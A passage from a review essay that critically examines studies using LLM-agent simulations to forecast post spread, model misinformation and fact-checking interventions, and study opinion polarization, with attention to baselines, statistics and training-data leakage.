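Toxicity matching is the share of reshares that join users with similar histories of engaging with hateful content, minus the same share among follow links. A positive value means that reshares join similar users more often than follow links do. On this measure, the rule based on toxicity had less than a fifth of the full simulator's error, and even the rule that gives everyone the same chance had a smaller error than the simulator. The full simulator beat both rules on structural virality but was not the best on any of the four measures. Huang does not report errors on these measures for the independent cascade and threshold models, although the rule that gives everyone the same chance works much like the independent cascade model.

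The toxicity result depends heavily on one cascade. For the posts against trans people and against Muslims, the full simulator was off by only 0.015 each. For the post against diversity programmes, it gave −0.106 instead of +0.102, which accounts for nearly all of its average error. But the real value for that post was calculated from only 19 links between users with known histories, and its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.097 to +0.269. The simple rule may therefore have had a lower error only because its prediction happened to match noise in the data.

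The measure of hostility isn't very informative either, because at least 97 per cent of the users in each hateful cascade were hostile to the group concerned. Any simulator that spreads the post among these users will get a figure close to that. Huang emphasises that only the full simulator distinguished hateful posts from harmless ones when the population stayed the same, since the rules don't use the text. This is a real advantage, but some of it comes from the prompt, which gives hostile users with a toxic history a 0.7 to 0.95 probability of sharing inflammatory posts, and most users a 0.5 to 0.8 probability of sharing uncontroversial posts that match their interests.

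The real cascades are partly reconstructions, too. Huang couldn't get the path of each reshare from Bluesky's records, so the program attached each user to the most recent earlier sharer they followed, or to the original post if there was none. In the cascade against trans people, 52 per cent of the users had no follow links to other sharers, so they were attached directly to the original post. The broad, shallow shape that the simulators had to match may therefore result partly from this procedure.

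### Simulating the future to judge the present

Simulated cascades can also serve as input to fake-news detectors. These programs often work better when they have data on how a story has spread, but by the time that data is available, the story has already reached many people. *Ahead of the Spread* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AVOID, a system that simulates the spread before it happens and gives the result to the detector.

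A small text classifier first labels each story as real or fake. If its confidence is high, the process ends. Otherwise, DeepSeek-V3 runs a network of agents whose personas come from groups of similar real comments. Most agents are ordinary users who can view, like, comment on or forward the story. A few are "verifiers", modelled on influential users, who can also check facts and post warnings. The story starts from randomly chosen agents and spreads up to a fixed depth. A neural network then converts the simulated cascade into a list of numbers, combines that list with a similar one for the text, and classifies the story.

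AVOID was more accurate than every competing system that Gu and colleagues tested. On stories from the fact-checking site PolitiFact it reached 96.0 per cent, against 92.6 for the best competitor. On celebrity stories from GossipCop it reached 88.2 against 86.4, and on Weibo 93.6 against 91.8. The PolitiFact test set has only about 148 stories, so its lead there is about five stories. Simulating every story instead of only the difficult ones raised accuracy by roughly 1 per cent but used more than three times as many tokens.

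In another test, AVOID was given no real reshares and still did better than detectors given the first 30 per cent of the real interactions. On the PolitiFact stories, one competitor using only text scored 88.0 per cent, close to the 88.6 per cent scored by the best detector using real cascades. Much of the difference between systems therefore probably comes from how well they analyse the story's text, so AVOID's result doesn't mean that simulated spread is more informative than real spread.

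Gu and colleagues also compared simulated cascades with real ones:

| Average | PolitiFact, real | PolitiFact, simulated | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4.20 | 4.45 | 3.09 | 3.22 |
| Structural virality | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.30 | 2.19 |
| Links per user | 1.88 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.64 |
| Positive comments | 54.6% | 57.8% | 75.8% | 73.2% |
| Negative comments | 36.1% | 31.5% | 5.8% | 3.7% |

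These cascades are 4 to 6 per cent too deep, unlike those in OASIS. This result is less impressive than it appears because the simulation has a fixed limit on depth, and a suitable limit could produce a realistic average whatever the agents do. The graphs also contain more than reshares, so their structural virality isn't comparable with that of ordinary cascades, which are trees and always average fewer than 2 links per user.

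More importantly, the numbers are averages over each collection. A simulator could match all of them and still assign the deep cascades to the wrong stories. The comparison also doesn't separate fake stories from real ones, although the detector depends on the difference between them. AVOID's accuracy is better evidence that the simulation adds useful information, but that information may be the agents' opinion of the story and have little to do with how far it is likely to spread.

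### When memory passes for foresight

The agents' opinions of these stories may also come from memory. The PolitiFact and GossipCop stories are several years older than DeepSeek-V3, whose training data may well include articles debunking them. An agent that posts a warning could be recalling a published verdict. Verifiers could also find that verdict with their fact-checking tools if the relevant pages are still online.

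In any test on past events, the model's training data may include the outcome. Suppose a researcher uses a model trained in 2024 to simulate the spread of a rumour from 2015. If the rumour became famous, the training data probably mentions it many times, and the agents may treat the post as important for that reason. Rumours that nobody noticed will barely appear in the data. The simulation would then produce larger cascades for the posts that really spread, and would appear to have a predictive ability that it would lack for new posts.

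Hiding the date or telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove what it has learned, so *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) disguises the events instead. Its timelines cover five real episodes: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, the conflict between the United States and Iran, the American ruling on TikTok, the threatened removal of the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq exchange, and Donald Trump's tariffs. Each timeline combines news reports with social media reactions.

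The program replaces the names in a timeline and moves all its dates by the same random number of days, up to 180 in either direction, so the gaps between events stay the same. Three language models then try to identify the episode. If they recognise only the type of event, the program changes more names or dates and they try again, for up to five rounds. If any model names the episode with high confidence, the program rejects the episode. A last check repairs passages that no longer make sense.

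The forecasting model sees the disguised timeline up to a certain date and gets two kinds of question. It has to state the probability that an event will happen within a given period, and the date on which a future event will occur. With 25 cut-off dates per episode, there are 125 forecasting points and 25,364 probability questions in each of two languages. If *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the score is

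$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\sum_q w_q\,|p_q-y_q|}{\sum_q w_q}\right)$$

The weights *w* are lower for events far in the future and for very short periods. Answering 50 per cent every time gives a score of 50. Date questions are scored on a similar scale, where always guessing the middle of the relevant 30-day period gives about 50.

The formula rewards overconfidence. A model that estimates a 70 per cent chance of an event can expect a score of 58 if it reports that estimate, and 70 if it reports 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with two standard formulas that reward reporting the actual estimate, and the ranking of the models did not change.

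| System | Probabilities | Dates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |
| MiroFish, running on Doubao | 63.7 | 62.4 | 63.1 |

All six models did better than a simple rule based on how often similar events have occurred, which scored 53.8 on the probability questions. The mistake that lowered their scores most was expecting a story in the news to keep developing over the next few days. When Wang and colleagues removed the questions that test for this, the average score rose by 7.2 points. A forecaster of posts could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a post now spreading quickly will continue to do so.

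The last row of the table comes close to testing MiroFish's claims. Doubao scored 63.4 when asked directly and 63.1 when MiroFish used it to run a simulation first, so the simulated discussion used more computation without improving the forecast. Two other methods that combine several model calls, one based on planning and one on debate, lowered the score by 1.3 and 2.9 points. The result covers one underlying model and five episodes, so it doesn't rule out a benefit with other models or episodes.

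Restoring the real names and dates raised the scores on probability questions by only 1.0 point on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that these answers depend little on memory. The difference could also be small because the models partly recognised the disguised episodes, although the attempts to identify the episodes make this less likely.

SocietyBench tests forecasts of world events, not of how many people will share a post. Disguise would be harder to use for posts, because people often share them for the names they contain. Giving a famous singer an invented name, for example, changes a rumour about that singer. For forecasts of spread, it is safer to use posts published after the model's training ended, as Liu and colleagues did.

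### What companies claim

Companies already sell forecasts of this kind. In a March press release, Socialtrait (2026) announced Social Media Multiverse, a simulated social network that brands can use to see which of two campaigns spreads further before they publish either. Each simulated person has more than 50 traits and remembers earlier interactions. The company claims "86% validated accuracy across industries and geographies".

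The release gives no test method, dataset or baseline for the 86 per cent figure, and it doesn't define accuracy. The figure could refer to survey answers, the choice between two adverts or the number of shares, which differ greatly in difficulty. If 86 per cent of a brand's posts fail to take off, a program that always predicts failure is also 86 per cent accurate. But if the task is to pick the better of two equally promising captions, guessing would be right half the time, so 86 per cent would be impressive.

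Socialtrait also quotes an executive at the insurer ICICI PruLife, who reports that a caption recommended by the platform got 50 per cent more engagement than one planned by a leading advertising agency. The result comes from real users, which most academic simulations lack. But it is a single comparison, chosen by the seller, and the release doesn't mention whether the two captions were shown to similar audiences at the same time. A client could check the claim by running twenty pairs of captions on randomly divided audiences and counting how often the platform's choice wins. If the platform were only guessing, it would win fifteen or more of the twenty about 2 per cent of the time.

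### What a fair forecast test needs

The researcher has to fix the forecast before the outcome is known, along with the model, the prompt, the network and the rule for turning several runs into one number. Someone who tries four prompts on two networks has eight forecasts, and one of them may come close by luck. Storing the forecast with a public timestamp prevents the researcher from choosing among them later.

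The posts must be new to the model and to the people who set up the simulation. They should also be a random sample of what accounts publish, including the many posts that barely spread. For each post, the simulated population should be built from information available when it was published, such as the author's followers and a sample of other users with similar interests.

Several baselines take little enough work to include every time. One is the median number of reshares of the author's previous posts. If the forecast is made ten minutes after publication, another is the number of reshares so far, multiplied by the usual growth from that point on. The language model used in the simulation should also estimate the number directly from the text and the author's profile, because the MiroFish result shows that a simulation may add nothing to the direct estimate. All methods must get the same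 information at the same time.

Each forecast also needs repeated runs, which Yang and colleagues made for only two of their 198 rumours. If a post reaches 1,000 users in half the runs and 20 in the other half, the average is 510, which is not the result of any run. Reporting the range of results is more useful, for example as an interval that contains 80 per cent of the runs. Over many posts, about 80 per cent of the real outcomes should fall inside their intervals. With 200 posts, chance alone moves this share by about 3 percentage points.

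Because a few posts get far more reshares than the rest, a forecast of a single number should be scored by its ratio to the actual count. If a post gets 100 reshares, forecasts of 1,000 and 10 are then equally wrong, whereas a score based on differences would penalise the forecast of 1,000 ten times as much.

A test of 200 posts with 50 runs each would need 10,000 runs. At the speed of the rumour replays, with 300 agents and 30 steps per run, the test would take about 4,300 chip-hours, less than a third of what 30 steps with a million agents require. Adding the people who see a post and ignore it would take more computing time, since they usually far outnumber the sharers. A researcher can limit the increase by simulating only a sample of them and weighting each one in the final total by the number of people it represents.

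## Simulating false information and measures against it

Most simulations of false information compare false stories with true ones, or a network that has fact-checking with one that doesn't, rather than forecasting the reach of a particular post. The agents' errors often don't cancel out in such a comparison, because a language model may identify a claim as false and not share it when a person would.

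### What people do

Most of these simulations try to reproduce a finding about human users of Twitter. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people had tweeted more than 4.5 million times. They used verdicts from six fact-checking organisations, which agreed on 95 to 98 per cent of them. They found that false stories spread farther, faster, deeper and more broadly than true ones in every category, with the largest gap in politics. The top 1 per cent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the gap largely to human behaviour rather than bots, so reproducing it is a natural test for agents that stand in for people.

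The sample contains only stories that a fact-checker had examined. It leaves out ordinary true news that nobody checked, so the result doesn't cover everything people share.

The later paper *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) also changed how researchers interpret the difference in depth. Large cascades tend to be deeper and broader than small ones whatever their subject, so Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, and the differences in shape disappeared. They conclude that the two kinds of news probably spread in much the same way and differ mainly in how infectious they are. Agents would therefore only have to share false stories somewhat more readily to reproduce the human pattern, including the greater depth.

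The finding also weakens the case for warning users about stories that reached them through long chains of shares. Ugander told Stanford News (2021) that platforms could use such warnings if false news typically travelled that way. Among stories shared by the same number of people, though, the warnings would appear on true ones about as often as on false ones.

### Four pairs of stories in OASIS

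In their million-agent rumour experiment, with activation probabilities of 0.1 for core users and 0.01 for the rest, Yang and colleagues had celebrity accounts publish four pairs of stories. The pairs, in shortened form, were:

| Topic | Story labelled true | Story labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Amazon is expanding drone delivery in some cities | Amazon will get rid of all its delivery drivers within two years |
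| Education | Harvard will pay full tuition for students from poorer families | Harvard is raising fees for everyone despite its new scholarships |
| Entertainment | *Avengers: Forever* has broken box-office records | Marvel will make no more superhero films |
| Health | Regular exercise reduces the risk of chronic disease | Exercise will be unnecessary in five years |

Over time, the agents posted more about the rumours than about the true stories. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents, like people, engage more with novel and emotionally provocative posts.

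The experiment is small despite its million agents, because it compares only four pairs of true and false stories. If each version were equally likely to have the higher count, the false one would have it in all four pairs in one experiment out of sixteen. The count includes every post about a story, so it doesn't separate posts that repeat a rumour from posts that dispute it.

The true and false versions differ in more than their truth. Every false story ends with at least one hashtag, such as #EducationCrisis, and none of the true ones do. Most of the false stories announce a loss (of jobs, money or a film series), while the true ones are good news or familiar advice. The agents also could not have looked up which version was true. Marvel had released no film called *Avengers: Forever* when the paper came out, so one of the "true" stories is invented. The run is therefore evidence that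 agents prefer dramatic posts with hashtags to sober posts without them. Isolating the effect of truth would take dozens of stories, each with dramatic and sober versions of both the true and the false claim, all with the same hashtags.

The agents behaved quite differently in the Reddit experiment with false statements, such as the claim that the Battle of France took place in Seattle. In the example Yang and colleagues print, the comments move from surprise and curiosity to partial disagreement and then to complete rejection. The difference may arise because the model could know from its training data that the battle took place in France, but not what Amazon would do over the next two years.

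### MOSAIC, where true news does better

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from MIDSim's, got the opposite result from the OASIS run. Its simulated network resembles X, starts with 50 agents and runs for 40 time steps. The feed holds up to 15 posts from followed accounts and 10 from others, mostly ordered by age. About one news post in ten is false. The false stories came from NewsGuard, whose journalists track misinformation, and the true ones from major news outlets in February 2025. The team ran the network on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three models from 2024 and early 2025.

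Liu and colleagues first compared agents with people. They surveyed 204 participants about their background, values, hobbies and life events, and the program turned each person's answers into one agent's persona. People and agents then reacted to the same 30 posts. On average, people gave 2.17 more likes per post and agents wrote 1.87 more comments, but neither difference was statistically significant. People also made 0.80 more shares per post. Liu and colleagues call this difference marginal, although its *p*-value of 0.04 is below the usual limit of 0.05. They conclude that the agents closely mirror human engagement.

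This conclusion is too strong for a test of misinformation. A difference that isn't significant may still be large, especially with only 30 posts. More importantly, only a tenth of the posts, or about three, were false, and the comparison averaged them with the rest. If the agents had ignored all three while people shared them eagerly, the averages would hardly have changed. Liu and colleagues found a significant difference in at least one reaction for 14 of 52 demographic groups, roughly twice as many as chance alone would produce. The 14 included conservative and very conservative participants but not liberals.

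Without fact-checking, true posts in the simulation drew three to five times as many reactions per post as false ones. Agents shared the 134 false posts only four times in total across the three models. Liu and colleagues present this as a clear break with the human pattern. But they looked for popular, non-political articles only when collecting true news, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap.

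### Three kinds of fact-checking

Liu and colleagues then tested three measures. In community fact-checking, modelled on X's Community Notes, agents can attach notes to misleading posts and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. In third-party fact-checking, a separate language model reviews five posts per step, prioritising those with many reactions or flags. It labels each post true, false or unverified, and removes those it rates as false with at least 90 per cent confidence. The hybrid version combines the two measures and lowers the confidence required for removal to 70 per cent for posts that have community notes.

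The abstract of the paper presents all three as successes that reduced the spread of false content and raised engagement as well. The counts in the paper tell a more mixed story. Dividing the sum of likes, shares and comments by the number of posts gives these reactions per post:

| Agents' model | Posts | No checks | Community | Third party | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | True | 17.1 | 24.7 | 38.3 | 35.4 |
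| DeepSeek-V3 | False | 3.5 | 3.0 | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | True | 0.8 | 2.6 | 17.1 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4o | False | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | True | 3.0 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 43.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | False | 0.9 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.3 |

With every model, false posts got more reactions under third-party checks than without checks, and with GPT-4o they got about 35 times as many. Some of these reactions may have been harmless, since most were comments and a comment can contradict a post. But GPT-4o agents also shared false posts 31 times under third-party checks, compared with twice without checks. Only community checks with DeepSeek, and community or hybrid checks with Claude, reduced reactions to false posts.

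The rise in reactions to true posts is also hard to attribute to fact-checking. With Claude, the third-party checker correctly identified none of the false posts, yet true posts drew almost fourteen times as many reactions as without checks. The prompt may be responsible instead, because agents in the fact-checking conditions also received instructions to watch for false content. A control run with the same instructions but no working fact-checker would separate the two effects.

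The checkers made many mistakes. In the GPT-4o runs, only 22 per cent of the posts that the third-party checker called false were false, and it found 64 per cent of the false posts. With web search, it found all the false posts, but still only 22 per cent of the posts it called false were false. With search and ten posts per step instead of five, 51 per cent of the posts it called false were false, and it found 90 per cent of the false posts. The hybrid scheme with Claude gave the best result. Every post it called false was false, and it found 81 per cent of the false posts. On a real platform, where true posts far outnumber false ones, a checker that is wrong about four out of five posts it calls false would do serious damage to true news.

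### Why agents avoid falsehoods

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for their agents' caution. The model may pass over false claims because it is less confident about them. It has also had safety training, in which a company further trains a language model to give helpful, honest and harmless answers. This training discourages spreading misinformation, and its effect can persist when the prompt asks the model to play an ordinary user. Huang's agents similarly refused to reshare hateful posts.

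The two explanations need different remedies. If the model knows too much, researchers can use claims that are newer than its training data. If it is reluctant, newer claims won't help, because it may avoid anything that looks like a rumour. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, suggests taking a base model, which hasn't had safety training, and fine-tuning it on the writing of the people to be simulated. Liu and colleagues didn't run such a model, so their experiment can't show how much each cause contributed.

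The bias is useful for some purposes, such as the detector that Gu and colleagues built, which works better if agents react differently to false stories. But in a simulated public, it can make a weak remedy look strong. Suppose that each person who shares a false story exposes 12 others to it, and 10 per cent of these share it in turn. Each sharer then leads to 1.2 more, and the story grows. If a warning label lowers the rate to 9 per cent, each sharer leads to 1.08 more, so the story still grows, but more slowly. Now suppose that agents also share at a rate of 10 per cent without the label, but at 2 per cent with it, because the label marks the claim as false and the model has been trained not to pass on false claims. Each sharer then leads to only 0.24 more, and the story dies out. Someone relying on the simulation would recommend a label that barely works on people.

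Agents may also reject a false story before anyone labels it. The measured effect of the label is then too small, because there was little spread left to prevent. But a reader who looks only at the end of the run will see that the story did not spread and may conclude that the label stopped it. Community notes have a further advantage among agents, because the agents that write, rate and read a note all run on the same model and will tend to agree about what is false, whereas people often disagree.

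A simulation can match the average rate of sharing and still be wrong about who believes false claims. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) warns that simulations can misjudge what drives misinformation if their agents don't reproduce how belief in false claims depends on a person's social circle and other traits. A measure that relied on such a simulation to target the most susceptible users would reach the wrong people.

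### Accuracy labels and blocked accounts

An earlier study, *Large Language Model-driven Multi-Agent Simulation for News Diffusion Under Different Network Structures* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), compared labels with a much cruder measure. It simulated about 300 agents using a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Each agent had an age, a gender and high or low scores on five personality traits. The best-connected agent received one of five false political stories. For seven days, every agent that had received the story decided whether to send it to all its contacts.

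The researchers used three networks with about 12 contacts per agent: a random one, a scale-free one with hubs, and a "high-brokerage" one made of tight groups with few links between them. The story spread fastest in the scale-free network and slowest in the high-brokerage one, where it quickly filled a group but had trouble leaving it. They then compared three measures:

- Agents had to write a comment when they shared the story, in the hope that this would make them think. It made no significant difference. Some agents shared the story in order to ask their friends whether it was true.
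- Once the story had reached 10 per cent of the network, agents learned that it was false. Compared with no measure, this significantly reduced sharing in the random and high-brokerage networks but not in the scale-free one.
- At the same 10 per cent mark, the platform blocked the best-connected fifth of the agents that scored high on openness or extraversion. This significantly reduced sharing in all three networks.

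Li and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on the network and that blocking matters most where there are hubs. This is plausible, but it depends little on the language model. A blocked account can't share anything, whatever its persona, so removing dozens of well-connected accounts would also slow a story down in a simulation with simple fixed rules. Labelling is the measure that depends on how agents react, and here the simulation uses GPT-3.5's reaction to being told that a story is false in place of a person's.

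Li and colleagues also left out every run in which the first agent declined to share. This makes sense for studying how a story spreads once it has started, but it removes some of the best evidence on whether agents will share false news at all and makes them look more willing than they were.

The personality results have a similar weakness. Agents with high extraversion or openness shared more, and Li and colleagues take the agreement with human studies as a sign that the method is reliable. But the prompt defined extraversion as being sociable and told agents to decide "based on your personality," so a model can produce this pattern by following the prompt, even if it can't otherwise predict who shares false news.

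### From no spread to 83 per cent

Hu, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Rumor Spreading in Social Networks using LLM Agents*, varied the settings more widely. They used GPT-4o-mini in networks of 100 agents and in a 168-agent network copied from Facebook. In each of 500 rounds, one agent read the posts it had received, wrote a new one for its friends, and marked each of four rumours as true or false. The rumours were that the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu is not dead, that someone has found a living dinosaur in Yellowstone National Park, that real people operate large language models, and that three ales a day can heal cancer.

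Depending on the settings, the largest share of agents that believed a rumour ranged from none to 83 per cent. Three groups of settings made most of the difference:

| Setting | What Hu and colleagues changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Random, scale-free, small-world or Facebook | Up to 50 per cent in the small-world network, less in the others |
| Persona | From "won't easily accept any rumors" to accepting them despite doubts | Belief fell steadily as agents became more sceptical |
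| Who starts and who posts | Random agents or those with the most friends | All four rumours spread widely only when popular agents both started them and posted most |

This range shows how sensitive the simulation is to its settings. It can't be read as a range of likely outcomes for a real rumour, because Hu and colleagues had no human data for choosing between settings. The persona setting is the clearest example of the problem. A researcher who writes in the prompt that agents believe rumours easily will get a network in which rumours spread widely, and can get the opposite by changing one sentence.

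The networks being compared differ in the number of friends per agent and the length of the run, as well as in structure. Agents had 4 friends on average in the small-world network, about 8 in the random and scale-free ones, and 20 in the Facebook one. Hu and colleagues suggest that well-connected agents resist rumours better because they see more varied information. Among agents that tend to recognise falsehoods, having more friends also means seeing more rebuttals, which may not be true of people. The Facebook run was also shorter, with about three posts per agent compared with five in the smaller networks. The dinosaur rumour gained believers at a nearly constant rate, so the length of the run affects how many agents believe it at the end.

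The prompt itself may have led some agents to believe rumours. Each time an agent posted, it saw the full list of rumours and had to judge every one, including those no friend had passed on to it. The sample answers in the prompt also included a user who believes that Donald Trump will be president of Greece. Running the simulation without planting any rumour would show how many agents believe one anyway.

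Agents mostly rejected the claims about Ceaușescu and language models, but rejected those about health and nature less often. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model contains more knowledge about history and engineering, but they can't check this because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. Most topics had only one rumour, so the difference could equally come from the form of the claim. Ceaușescu's death in 1989 is a settled fact, but a discovery in Yellowstone could have happened after the model's training ended. The rumour about ale and cancer fits this explanation less well, since the training data surely includes statements that alcohol doesn't cure cancer.

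### Suspending accounts or cutting links

In AgentSociety's experiment on the real case of the chained woman in Xuzhou, Piao and colleagues studied inflammatory messages, which can be false or accurate. These messages reached substantially more agents than neutral ones and caused stronger emotions. The agents' caution about falsehoods evidently doesn't extend to everything upsetting. The model's training data may also have included accounts of the real public outcry over the case, in which case the agents were partly repeating it.

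Piao and colleagues used a language model to identify inflammatory messages. Suspending the accounts that repeatedly sent these messages reduced both their spread and their emotional intensity more than removing the network connections that had carried them. The researchers take this as support for moderation aimed at users.

Suspension was the more severe measure, however. If an account with 20 contacts sends inflammatory messages to five of them, removing those links leaves it with 15 contacts, while suspension leaves it with none. Suspension may have worked better because it cuts more links. A fairer comparison would adjust the limit for suspension until both measures removed the same number of links or blocked the same number of harmless messages. Piao and colleagues report the results as curves for spread and emotion, which don't show how much ordinary conversation either measure blocked.

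Afterwards, they interviewed the agents about why they had shared messages on the case. The agents mentioned sympathy and worry, a duty to inform others, and the hope of drawing public attention and getting institutions to respond. These answers may be poor evidence of what drove the sharing. Liu and colleagues analysed the reasons MOSAIC's agents gave for their actions and found that 13.5 per cent of the reasons for flagging a post were positive in tone, and that the agents' stated reasons did little to explain which posts became popular. The motives given in the Xuzhou interviews are also notably respectable. People sometimes share an inflammatory post to provoke opponents or amuse their friends, but a model trained to be helpful and harmless is unlikely to give either reason. If a platform used such interviews to design an appeal to its users' sense of duty, it might find that many of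 them had shared the post for other reasons.

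## Simulating polarization and changes to the feed

AgentSociety's Xuzhou experiment measured how far inflammatory messages spread. It is harder to tell whether such messages also polarize people, partly because researchers use the word "polarization" for three different things. Extremity means that opinions move away from the middle. Segregation means that people follow and reshare only their own side. Hostility, or affective polarization, means that people dislike and distrust the other side, however close their views are.

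A population can have any of these without the others, so a study's result can depend on which measure it uses. Suppose 100 agents rate a planned road from −2 (strongly against) to 2 (strongly for). If all of them end at −2, their average distance from neutral is 2, the highest possible value, but their standard deviation, which measures how much they differ, is 0. If half end at −2 and half at 2, both measures equal 2. A study that reports only the average distance from neutral would therefore rate the unanimous group as just as polarized as the split one.

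### Opinions that grow more extreme

In the OASIS experiment about Helen, a writer of westerns who might attempt a more ambitious novel, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce group polarization, the tendency of discussion to make opinions more extreme. They gave the 196 core users cautious views at the start and let them interact. A language model judged that the users' advice became more extreme, and the shift was stronger when the agents used an uncensored model, one without the usual safety restrictions.

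Since every agent started on the cautious side, the experiment shows a group becoming more extreme, not a population splitting into camps. The shift could also come from a built-in bias toward caution in the model, which would make the agents more cautious even if they never read one another's posts. Running the experiment with a group that starts with bold views would help to separate the two explanations, since its members should become bolder if group polarization is the cause but more cautious if the model is biased. The judge may also rate a text as more extreme when only the wording has become more emphatic.

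*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) gives a reason to take the built-in preference seriously. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a classical model of opinion change, people average their own first opinion with those of others, so nobody can end up outside the initial range of opinions. The paper finds that agents from some families of language models stay within that range, while those from others move outside it, towards an "anchor" position that differs from the opinion they were given.

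AgentSociety's experiment on gun control also measures extremity, but it varies whom the agents hear from. Some agents discussed the issue freely, some received persuasive messages only from agents who agreed with them, and others only from agents who disagreed. More agents became extreme when they heard only from their own side than when they talked freely. Among those who heard only from opponents, most became more moderate and some changed sides.

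This design isolates the effect of exposure, but it can't show whether agents would seek out others who share their views if they could choose whom to interact with. The moderating effect of opponents may also be partly due to how easily language models are persuaded.

### Two camps, or agreement on the facts

In *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) let 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents choose whom to talk to. Each agent had an opinion on one issue, on a five-point scale from left to right, but no age, job or background. The issues were party preference, gun control and an abortion ban. In each round, an agent wrote down reasons for its opinion, chose a contact or a stranger, and wrote a message to persuade that agent. The recipients then updated their opinions. Two agents stayed linked until one of them declined to keep talking.

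At the start, 40 per cent of the agents were neutral. By the end, that share had fallen to 22.5 per cent on party preference, 5.1 per cent on abortion and 0.4 per cent on gun control. Most of the agents that stopped being neutral moved to the left. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that already agreed. Right-leaning agents sometimes switched to the left after talking to another right-leaning agent, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right.

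The researchers then added a step in which each agent checked its messages, reasons and opinions for consistency and rewrote them if necessary. With this step, the two camps were about equal in size, and the researchers conclude that the split results from social interaction rather than the model's bias. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The check removed only 9 to 52 per cent of the inconsistency, depending on the issue. It also makes agents more likely to keep the position they already hold, which helps both camps persist.

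They measured extremity as the average distance from neutral. They also measured segregation, and found that the share of conversations within a camp rose to between 48.5 and 88.3 per cent. Part of this rise would occur even if agents met at random, because neutral agents join a camp. With two equal camps, random meetings would fall within a camp 18 per cent of the time if 40 per cent of agents were neutral, and 50 per cent of the time if none were. The share of conversations with opponents is better evidence of segregation, because it was only 7 to 10 per cent, far less than two equal camps meeting at random would produce.

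Conversations with opponents did not reliably moderate these agents and sometimes made them more extreme, unlike in AgentSociety's experiment. Overlapping teams ran the two simulations and got different results on a question that matters a great deal for feed design.

Piao and colleagues also tried to reverse the split after 35 rounds. Prompting agents to be open-minded for five more rounds reduced their average distance from neutral by 11.8 per cent, and neutral messages from influential accounts reduced it by 8.8 per cent. Asking agents to seek out diverse opinions did little, because their contacts were by then nearly fixed. The researchers conclude that changing individuals may work better than changing the network. But a platform can't directly make its users open-minded, so the most effective treatment has no obvious counterpart in practice.

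In an earlier experiment, the agents ended up agreeing instead. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, had ten GPT-3.5 agents discuss 15 claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy. Each agent had a full persona, including a party preference. In each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a classifier scored the reaction from −2 to 2. The starting opinions were spread evenly over this scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

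In some runs, the prompt also gave agents confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's views. The weak version made them less likely to believe contrary information, and the strong version told them to dismiss it completely. The table shows the final opinions, averaged over the 15 topics:

| Claim under discussion | Confirmation bias in the prompt | Average opinion | Standard deviation |
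|---|---|---|---|
| False | None | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 |
| False | Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | None | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Weak | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| True | Strong | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the added bias, agents converged towards the accurate view, more firmly when rejecting a false claim than when accepting a true one. Even ten agents that all began by calling global warming a hoax ended up rejecting that claim, with an average opinion of −1.3. Agents that were repeatedly asked for their opinion without talking to other agents also drifted towards the truth. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the model's knowledge rather than from persuasion.

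Chuang and colleagues describe the effect of confirmation bias as fragmentation, but agents told to ignore contrary information mostly kept their existing disagreements rather than developing new ones. Under strong bias, the standard deviations were 1.24 and 1.52, compared with 1.49 at the start.

Both teams used GPT-3.5 for their main runs and got similar results with other models, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain why one population split and the other agreed. The topics probably explain much of the difference, since models strongly tend to deny that global warming is a hoax, whereas no fact settles whether abortion should be legal. In addition, only the agents in the later study had to persuade someone, and they chose their own contacts, while the ten agents in the earlier study met at random. When Piao and colleagues replaced their self-organised network with a random or unchanging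 one, one camp took over even on contested issues, so free choice of contacts seems necessary for two camps to survive among their agents.

Agents with party labels in their personas could still agree on facts. Running both kinds of topic with both random and chosen partners would show how much the topic and the way partners are selected each contribute. The runs would also have to use the same measures, because a population in which one camp takes over scores high on distance from neutral but low on standard deviation.

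### A minimal platform and its three problems

In these experiments the agents' opinions change and the platform hardly matters. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, instead keep the agents' politics fixed and study how the platform affects who follows whom and who gets attention. They therefore measure segregation, not extremity or hostility.

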